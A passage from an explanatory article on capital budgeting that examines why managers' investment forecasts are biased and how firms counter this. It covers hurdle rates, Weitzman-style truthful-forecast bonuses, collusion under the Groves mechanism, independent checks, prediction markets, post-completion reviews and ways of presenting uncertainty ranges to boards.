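Straight-line pay works for an investment only if the sponsor shares losses at the same rate as gains. Suppose the sponsor receives 1% of the factory's eventual NPV, whether positive or negative. With the managers' original probabilities for demand and construction cost, the sponsor loses $13,000 on average and has no financial reason to push for the factory. If the company pays 1% of any gain but collects nothing after a loss, the sponsor has a 15% chance of $146,500 and a 37.5% chance of $86,500. The average payment is then about $54,000, for a project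 that loses $1.3m on average. The second arrangement is more realistic because companies seldom charge managers for failed projects.

### What finance chiefs say about it

*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, a study in *Management Science*, reports how headquarters deal with these incentives. In spring 2010 the researchers sent a questionnaire to the finance chiefs of 992 companies in 11 Western European countries, and 115 replied. All the companies had at least two lines of business. The sample leans toward larger companies and German-speaking countries. The answers were anonymous, which encourages candor but kept the researchers from comparing them with what the companies did.

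About 71% of the finance chiefs agreed that division managers know their own businesses better than headquarters does. About 56% said that division managers try to influence how headquarters allocates capital, and the same share said that these managers prefer running large divisions to small ones. Nearly all the finance chiefs received detailed financial forecasts with investment proposals, but only about a third considered the forecasts relatively reliable, and 51% said that forecasts of cash flow and NPV were higher than the results.

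The researchers then asked how important nine practices were for getting truthful forecasts:

| Practice | Finance chiefs who rated it very or highly important |
|---|---|
| Tie division managers' pay to the whole company's results | 73% |
| Require information that headquarters can verify | 69% |
| Set the hurdle rate above the true cost of capital | 53% |
| Review investments after completion | 44% |
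| Guarantee each division a minimum budget | 33% |
| Give outside industry information relatively high weight | 24% |
| Use rules, such as payback, that count distant cash flows for less | 22% |
| Make more of a manager's pay depend on performance if the manager claims better prospects | 17% |
| Move managers between divisions | 13% |

These are opinions about usefulness, so they don't show which practices work. The differences between companies are more informative. Of the finance chiefs who saw serious conflicts of interest with division managers, 84% valued company-wide pay, against 62% of the others. For higher hurdle rates the pattern reversed, with 44% of the first group valuing them against 62% of the others. The second gap is only weakly significant, but one would expect the opposite if high hurdle rates were a good defense against biased forecasts.

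### Raising the hurdle rate

A high hurdle rate is an easy response to inflated proposals, because headquarters does not have to work out which ones are inflated. Its effect on the factory depends on which margin the sponsor entered:

| Hurdle rate | NPV with the honest $200 margin | NPV with the inflated $220 margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$8.7m | +$16.2m |
| 15% | +$1.6m | +$8.3m |
| 17% | −$0.8m | +$5.6m |

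At 15%, the honest proposal barely passes, while the inflated one looks about as good as the honest one did at 10%. At 17%, the company rejects the honest proposal and funds the inflated one. Sponsors can also work out how much they need to exaggerate at the new rate. At 15%, claiming a margin of $221 restores the original +$8.7m.

The higher discount rate also penalizes honest projects unevenly. Moving from 10% to 15% cuts the present value of a dollar due next year by 4% and that of a dollar due in ten years by 36%, so long-lived projects lose the largest share of their value, whoever proposed them.

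McKinsey's *Avoiding a risk premium that unnecessarily kills your project* estimates that adding three points to an 8% cost of capital cuts the present value of an acquisition by 30% to 40%, and argues that managers add far more than the risk justifies. If there is an even chance that cash flows will fall 40% below the base case, it puts the right addition at about 1.5 points. The right addition also depends on how long the project lasts. The same risk would lower the factory's average yearly cash from $16m to $12.8m, and over only five years it would take an addition of about nine points to reduce the present value by as much, so no single markup could be right for both projects. McKinsey recommends valuing several scenarios at the unadjusted cost of capital and weighting them by probability, which also makes the sponsor's assumptions visible.

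#### What high rates do to investment

Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected the rates that managers mentioned in conference calls with investors and analysts. They and a team of assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from 2002 to 2021 and recorded figures for about 2,500 large companies in 20 countries. Many companies appeared more than once, so the researchers could follow them over time.

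In the United States, the average gap between companies' discount rates and their own estimates of their cost of capital widened by about 2.5 percentage points over the period. Much of the increase came from companies' slowness to adjust their discount rates as the cost of capital fell. Only about a third of the rates had changed after three to four years. Gormsen and Huber found that when a company's gap grew by one point, its investment rate was 0.8 points lower over the next year, after they allowed for its market value, expected cash flows and other characteristics.

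On the calls, many managers said that stable rates prevent empire building. Gormsen and Huber found that companies with wider gaps invest less, but that is not evidence that the forgone projects were the bad ones. Companies with higher rates reported higher returns on their projects, as expected if they accepted only the best-looking proposals. Part of the gap is innocent, since many companies leave head-office costs out of a project's cash flows and raise the rate to cover them. Companies with more market power had widened the gap much more than those facing strong competition, perhaps because they could afford to turn down profitable work.

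AFP (2026) surveyed 295 practitioners about hurdle rates in October 2025. Of their organizations, 62% used the calculated cost of capital as the hurdle rate and 38% set a higher rate, which was more common among smaller and privately held organizations. In the European survey, larger companies more often valued a padded rate as a defense against biased forecasts. AFP did not ask about that purpose, so smaller companies may be adding a margin for other reasons.

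### Paying for truthful forecasts

A company can penalize people for inaccurate forecasts instead of penalizing every proposal. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), Weitzman analyzed a bonus rule that Soviet planners had introduced five years earlier. Under the old system, factory managers earned bonuses for meeting targets, so they pleaded for low ones. The new rule let them choose their own target and paid more for a higher one.

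Let F be the forecast, y the result and B a fixed amount. The manager earns a rate b on the forecast, a lower rate a on each unit above it, and pays a higher penalty c for each unit below it:

- If y is at or above F, the bonus is B + bF + a(y − F).
- If y is below F, the bonus is B + bF − c(F − y).

Suppose the manager considers raising the forecast by one unit. If the result ends up above the forecast, that unit earns b instead of a, a gain of b − a. If the result falls short, the unit earns b but costs c, a loss of c − b. Let p be the chance that the result falls short. Raising the forecast pays until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

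(1 − p)(b − a) = p(c − b)

p = (b − a) / (c − a)

The best forecast is therefore a particular percentile of what the manager really expects. With rates of $1, $2 and $3 a unit, p is (2 − 1)/(3 − 1), or one half, and the manager does best by reporting the median. Here is the head of sales's bonus under the three demand cases, with B set at zero:

| Forecast | Demand is 60,000 (25%) | Demand is 100,000 (50%) | Demand is 140,000 (25%) | Average bonus |
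|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | $120,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 | $160,000 |
| 100,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 | $240,000 | $180,000 |
| 140,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 | $280,000 | $160,000 |

The company can ask for a different percentile by changing the rates. The best forecast is the 10th percentile with rates of $1, $2 and $11, and the 90th with $1, $10 and $11, so one forecast on each set of rates would give both ends of an 80% range. But no choice of rates makes the mean the best forecast for every distribution. An engineer on rates of 1, 2 and 3 would honestly report the median construction cost of $52m, and the model would still leave out the $2.4m that the risk of the cost reaching $64m adds to the mean.

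Laboratory work supports the general idea. In *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm*, Scheele, Thonemann and Slikker studied a sales department that knows more about demand than the operations department that orders the stock. Their model charged sales for forecast errors. According to a summary from the University of Cologne, penalizing forecasts more heavily when they were too high gave the best results. Financial rewards improve accuracy less than they reduce bias. In the trial by Bloom and colleagues, the rewards that removed most of small firms' optimism raised the share of forecasts within 10% of the outcome by only 0.9 percentage points for each extra $100.

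#### What breaks the rule

For an investment, the biggest weakness is that the company pays the bonus only if it builds the factory. Suppose the sponsor is certain that demand will be 80,000 units. An honest forecast leads to rejection and no bonus. A forecast of 100,000 leads to approval and a $200,000 bonus less a $60,000 penalty, so the sponsor gains $140,000 by lying.

The company could fix this by setting B at −$177,200, so that a forecast at the break-even demand of 88,600 units earns nothing. The sponsor would then lose money on any factory that could not break even, whatever the forecast, and would prefer the company not to build it. As with straight-line pay, the company must be willing to collect money from its managers. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes (2006), in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, point out that rules like Weitzman's do not lead managers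 to report honestly when several divisions compete for the same money.

Effort also changes the forecast. If the head of sales can win a missing order with extra work that feels like a cost of $2.50, less than the $3 penalty, then 2.5 replaces c in the formula and p rises to 1/1.5, or 67%. The head of sales forecasts high and then works to catch up. The company may want this, but it is less welcome if the head of sales closes the gap with discounts that cost the company more than the orders are worth. A manager who dislikes risk will tend to forecast low.

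A manager may also hold back if a good year leads to a harder target. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman left it out of the formal model, but thought the new rule made it less acute because the planners intended to fix the rates for five years. The encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect* reports that the effect survived when Soviet policymakers lengthened the plan period to five years during perestroika. It may be weaker among senior managers in companies. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) used annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and found that targets rose after good results, but that managers who had done well then found their next target easier.

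The rules that economists designed for divisions competing for money are vulnerable to collusion. The best known, the Groves mechanism, pays each manager a share of the division's own actual profit plus the profit that the other divisions report. A manager acting alone does best by reporting truthfully. But if all the managers exaggerate together, each one raises the others' pay.

Arnold and colleagues tested this with pairs of participants who ran two divisions for ten rounds. When the pairs could send each other anonymous messages, average misreporting under the Groves mechanism more than tripled and stayed high to the last round. Random audits brought it down almost to the level without messages. Participants who shared the whole company's profit misreported less than any Groves group, and headquarters earned more. The finance chiefs also put company-wide pay at the top of their list.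 With two divisions, though, each manager bears much of the loss from a bad project. In the European survey, companies with four or more lines of business rated company-wide pay lower than the others did (66% against 78%).

### Checks that do not depend on the sponsor

#### Independent estimates

An independent estimate is useful if its author gains nothing from approval and has not seen the sponsor's number. AFP found that about 40% of organizations already check their cost of capital with outsiders, mostly investment banks and consulting firms. But the sponsor does not usually set the cost of capital, and a bank that will earn a fee if an acquisition goes ahead is hardly independent.

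The main objection is that outsiders know less. Of the European finance chiefs, 71% said this even of headquarters. An outside estimator can price a building or check what competitors charge, which would have caught the $220 margin, but may not know what the factory's largest customer plans to order. The best evidence for independence is a 2000 laboratory experiment by Chow, Hwang and Liao, which Arnold and colleagues summarize. Participants misreported less when a third person allocated the money and audited the reports than under two pay rules designed to induce honesty.

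#### Layers of approval

In the European survey, headquarters decided on major investments at 97% of companies. The threshold for central approval varied widely, with a median of €0.5m, and on average 39% of capital spending never went to headquarters for explicit approval. That share was 32% at companies whose finance chiefs saw serious conflicts of interest and 44% at the others. A low threshold lets headquarters see more projects, but it also gives sponsors a reason to split one project into several that fall below it.

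Headquarters received a median of 20 proposals a year and approved 78% on average. That could mean divisions send up only their best ideas or that headquarters seldom rejects any, and the survey cannot distinguish between the two. MIT Sloan Management Review warns that a forceful manager can sometimes win money for a project that the numbers don't justify. Approvers at each extra layer also tend to read the same spreadsheet, so a fourth approver adds little if the first three had no way to test the $220 figure.

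#### Internal prediction markets

In a prediction market, employees trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. A contract might pay $1 if the factory's orders exceed 88,600 units in its first year. If it trades at 40 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 40%. A salesperson who has heard that the largest customer is testing a rival's product can profit by selling, without contradicting the head of sales in a meeting.

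Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, examined markets at Google, Ford and a third company. The markets forecast better than the companies' own experts, with an average squared error as much as 25% lower, though Google's tended to be optimistic. Most of those markets settled fairly soon, but a contract on the factory's demand would tie up traders' stakes for years, and the company would have to cancel it if it decided not to build. A sponsor could also buy enough contracts in a thin market to push up the price, and would consider the expense worthwhile. A company would do better to start with questions that it can settle before the decision, such as whether the contractors' lowest bid will be below $52m.

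#### Reviews after completion

Only 44% of the European finance chiefs considered reviews of completed projects important for truthful forecasts, even though audits reduced misreporting in the laboratory. The researchers suggested that top managers dislike abandoning projects they approved, and that it is hard to tell a biased forecast from bad luck. In companies with four or more lines of business, 62% rated reviews important, compared with 29% in the others, perhaps because one failure among many projects embarrasses management less.

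If the factory sells 60,000 units, the sales staff can fairly say that they gave weak demand a 25% chance, so the shortfall may be bad luck. The margin is easier to judge, because the first year's invoices will show whether customers paid the assumed price. A longer record helps separate bias from bad luck in the other estimates. If a sponsor's forecasts are honest medians and the outcomes are independent, each forecast has an even chance of being too high, and there is only about a 1% chance that nine or more out of ten will be.

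Reviewers also need a fair standard of comparison, because they see only the projects that the company approved, and those are more likely to have had estimates that were too favorable by chance, as with the company that chose the cheapest of three sites and spent $6m more than it expected. A sponsor whose projects fall short by the usual amount has probably done nothing wrong, so reviewers should look for sponsors whose projects fall short by much more. The company also has to keep the original forecast, with the name of the person who supplied it, and check it against the results even if that person now runs another division.

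## Putting the range in front of decision makers

Even if a company collects honest ranges, simulates the result and checks the costs against past projects, the directors will discuss a single NPV if that is what the first page of the board paper shows. That page should give the expected NPV, the chance of a loss, and the 10th and 90th percentiles. It should also list the two or three inputs that matter most, who supplied them, what those people stand to gain, and when the company can still stop the project.

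### A one-page summary for the factory

The page could begin with the three choices the company has, using the original margin of $200 and not the sponsor's $220:

| | Build now | Run a $3m market test, then decide | Outsource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected NPV | −$1.3m | +$1.7m | +$7.6m |
| Chance of a loss | About 1 in 2 | About 1 in 2 | None in the cases tested |
| 10th percentile | −$21.7m | −$6.3m | +$4.5m |
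| 90th percentile | +$14.7m | +$11.7m | +$10.6m |

Below that come the inputs that move the NPV of building now the most:

| Input | Range | NPV across the range | Supplied by | Interest in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working life | 3 to 7 years | −$12.2m to +$25.9m | Operations | Would run the factory |
| Demand | 60,000 to 140,000 units a year | −$21.7m to +$8.7m | Sales | Earns a bonus on units sold |
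| Construction cost | $46m to $64m | +$14.7m to −$3.3m | Engineering | Would manage construction |

The directors also need to know that the first table assumes a five-year life and relies on engineering's own cost range. If three and seven years are equally likely, the chance of a loss from building now rises to 62.5%. If the building's cost overran by 44%, the average for comparable buildings, the expected NPV of building now would be −$21.8m.

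The page ends with two conditions for stopping the project. After the market test, the company stops if the forecast is below 88,600 units a year. When fixed-price bids arrive, it stops if the lowest is above $60.7m, because the factory's receipts are worth no more than that even at full capacity. The finance director, not the sponsor, makes both decisions.

Leaving out any of these figures could mislead the board. Building now and testing first have the same chance of a loss, so a director who saw only that row would think the test was a waste of $3m. The 10th percentiles show the test's benefit when things go badly. The page gives the mean because the median would only repeat the original +$8.7m. Nobody has yet put a range on the $20 margin for outsourcing, but it would have to fall below about $4.50 a unit before the market test had the higher expected NPV.

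### Whether people use the range they see

Few experiments have tested this on professionals. Kreye, Goh and colleagues, in *Approaches to Displaying Information to Assist Decisions under Uncertainty*, ran one with 44 cost engineers at a conference on defence costs. All saw the same invented price history for a raw material, with low, medium and high forecasts. Thirteen people saw the forecasts as three lines, 15 as bars and 16 as a fan chart, in which shaded bands widen into the future. In the morning they forecast the price in 2014 and 2018 and gave their reasons. In the afternoon they were given a short explanation of the forecasts and their underlying assumptions, and did the task again.

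In the afternoon, 75% of the fan-chart group gave uncertainty as a reason for their forecast, against 13% of the bar-chart group and nobody in the three-line group. In the morning, without the explanation, only one person in the fan-chart group had mentioned it. Yet 12 of the 16 people in that group still gave a single figure in the afternoon, and only four gave a range, even though Kreye and colleagues counted answers such as "around £700" as ranges.

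The groups were small, and the prices were invented, so there was no true outcome to show whose forecasts were better. The experiment suggests that a good chart with an explanation makes professionals aware of uncertainty, but that most will still reduce it to one number. A board paper can counter this by including a question that directors cannot answer from a single number, such as whether the company could absorb a loss of $21.7m.

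People may also judge a proposal less favourably because it comes with a range. *Supplementary File A*, which accompanies a set of experiments on the British public, describes people dividing an imaginary £5,000 between a fund and cash, with a bonus for the highest earners. Some funds came with a single growth figure and others with a range around such a figure. In an experiment with 246 people, the average investment was £2,371 for single figures and £2,137 for ranges. In another, with 300 people, the averages were £2,731 and £2,645. People also rated the single figures as more accurate, at 5.9 against 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 10 when the range included a loss.

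The gap depended on people seeing both formats. When the researchers compared only the first choice that each of 632 people made, they found no reliable difference. Most of these people had never taken a finance course, and directors may behave differently. Still, a board that receives a range from one sponsor and a single figure from another is also seeing both formats, so the company should require the same format from every sponsor.

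### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A sponsor may fear that giving a range will look weak. Gilles Hilary, an accounting professor, and Chris Lobello tell a story in INSEAD Knowledge about a senior finance executive whose colleagues questioned him whenever he answered "about 5%". The questions stopped after he began bringing a stack of printouts to meetings, pointing to a line at random and answering "4.96%".

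Research on confident advisers partly supports him. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports that earlier studies found people tend to assume confident advisers know more, and prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when they cannot easily check who was right. Boards are often in that position, because it takes years to learn whether a forecast for a factory was accurate.

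But a numeric range does not seem to come across as a lack of confidence. Gaertig and Simmons ran 12 experiments with 17,615 people, mostly American sports fans recruited online. Participants predicted, for example, the total points in a football game, and then saw an adviser's best guess, either alone or with a range such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. They earned money for accurate predictions and could switch to the adviser's. Adding the range made them about 3 percentage points more likely to switch. It increased switching in 11 of the 12 experiments, though in several the increase was too small to be statistically reliable.

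The adviser was usually more accurate than the participants, so following the advice more often also improved their predictions slightly. But the range had a similar effect on how often they followed the advice when the researchers had made it random. A sponsor could therefore make a bad number more persuasive by putting a reasonable-looking range around it, as the carmaker's accountant did with plus or minus 20%. Directors should ask where a range came from before giving the sponsor credit for it.

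van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested official statistics on 5,780 people. Some participants read that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people, some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and some read instead that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". This table gives the average effects in four online experiments, measured in standard deviations:

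| Added to the number | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numeric range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a numeric range had no detectable effect on trust in the source. In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article showed no measurable loss of trust when the unemployment rate came with a range. But these figures described the present and came from statisticians with nothing to sell, and the readers were members of the public. Directors might judge a sponsor's forecast more harshly, particularly if they think the sponsor ought to know the answer. Rude (2023) predicted that single figures would seem more credible than ranges when people think the uncertainty is knowable. If so, engineering would risk more credibility by giving a range for the building than sales would by giving one for demand.

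### Formats that readers misread

Vague words are the least reliable way to convey uncertainty. In the online experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" thought the number no more uncertain than readers who saw 116,000 alone. People also differ widely in what they take words such as "likely" to mean, which helps anyone trying to persuade them. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, asked members of the public to report probabilities and academic researchers to report findings to policymakers. When the senders had a reason to persuade, they were 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers. They slanted the words more than the numbers, and readers believed them. A board should therefore not accept "demand is very likely to be strong" when it could get a probability.

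Readers also have trouble judging whether a range is wide. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, readers did not see the figure as noticeably more or less certain, because they had nothing to compare the range with. A director who reads that the factory's NPV could range from −$21.7m to +$14.7m should also see the $52m outlay and the ranges for the alternatives.

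A bare range also lets readers guess which part of it is most likely. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's views on climate change or gun laws influenced how they read ambiguous ranges. The factory's sponsor might expect a result near +$14.7m, and a sceptic one near −$21.7m. Printing the expected NPV and the chance of a loss beside the range makes such selective readings harder.

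A probability can hide how little its author knows. In *The Number is Evil*, a slide presentation that promotes simulation software, Ubani (2024) advises estimators to say 50% when they have no idea of the answer. A board could not tell that 50% from one based on 149 completed buildings, so the board paper should give the source of each important probability.

### SmithKline Beecham's process

Evidence from companies consists mostly of accounts by people who took part. The best known is Paul Sharpe and Tom Keelin's 1998 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, which describes how the drug company SmithKline Beecham divided development money between projects. According to a summary by R&D Today, the company used decision trees to give each project an upper and a lower valuation instead of a single one. A selection panel debated these valuations until everyone was content. An independent group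 of internal consultants then chose a portfolio and presented it to the panel, which could discuss the mix of projects without reopening the valuations.

This order makes it harder for a sponsor to dispute an unwelcome result by attacking the numbers. HSTalks' *Using decision analysis to optimise R&D investment*, a teaching talk on the case, gives the hypothetical example of a project leader who complains that a cut will cost the company $10m. The decision makers can answer that the same money will earn $15m elsewhere. If the factory's board had already agreed the valuations, it could answer its sponsor the same way, since outsourcing is worth $8.9m more than building now.

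R&D Today reports that people accepted the process as fair and that the new portfolio was projected to improve return on assets threefold. The consultancy EVERSANA says that SmithKline Beecham publicly claimed $2.6bn of added value. One of EVERSANA's executives helped publish an account of the work.

These accounts show that a large company can run such a process and that its managers will tolerate it, but not that the company earned more. The threefold improvement was projected from the same valuations used to choose the projects, so the optimizer's curse would have inflated the projected total. The accounts include no comparable company that kept the old process, and companies rarely publish articles about reforms that failed. A better test would compare the upper and lower valuations with what the projects eventually earned.

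### Drawing out doubt in the meeting

#### Premortems

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member writes down why. The factory's directors might imagine that it is year four and the plant is closing. Because members write separately, a junior manager can mention that the machinery may last only three years without first having to contradict the project's sponsor.

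There is better evidence that imagining a plan has failed lowers people's confidence in it than that it helps them identify the reasons for failure. In *The premortem*, Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. Supporters often say that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Klein attributed this to a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, but Collins points out that the study did not assess the quality of the reasons.

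Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, but the record of overruns suggests that sponsors usually are. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) noted that there were few controlled, randomized experiments on ways of evaluating plans. Researchers have tried the premortem on people other than students. *Improving Planning* used it with 52 army cadets in field exercises, and Gandhi (2021) used it with online participants who predicted basketball results or set health goals. None of these people were managers choosing an investment. A premortem takes perhaps half an hour, so a company can reasonably try one despite the limited evidence, as long as somebody turns the answers into wider ranges or new stopping points.

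#### An assigned critic

The board can also ask one person to argue against the proposal. This gives the critic permission to object, but colleagues may discount objections that they know the critic had to make. The evidence for this approach is indirect. The critic's task is much like that of the students who listed only the cons, whose confidence fell about half as much as the premortem group's. In the laboratory study by Chow, Hwang and Liao, an independent person reduced misreporting by auditing reports and allocating the money, not by arguing in a meeting. It would therefore be sensible to give the critic access to the model and time to check it. The critic should also have no stake in the result.

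#### A written record

Before the discussion, each director can write down the chance that demand will exceed 88,600 units and the chance that the building will cost more than $52m. The chair then sees any disagreement early, and the company can score the forecasts later.

Directors may not forecast better as a result, since finance chiefs learned little from their misses. The record is more useful for deciding whom to believe. In one of Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, with 1,076 baseball fans, people who had seen a model's past forecasts beside the actual results were 9 percentage points more likely to follow its advice. Part of that increase may have come from learning what a normal score was.

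Managers can also consult the record at reviews after completion, when they decide whether to continue with a project, as *Looking to the Past or to the Future* describes. The record is useful even if the company never builds the factory. Customers would order the same product from an outsourced supplier, so the company could still find out whether the head of sales or the head of operations had estimated demand more accurately.
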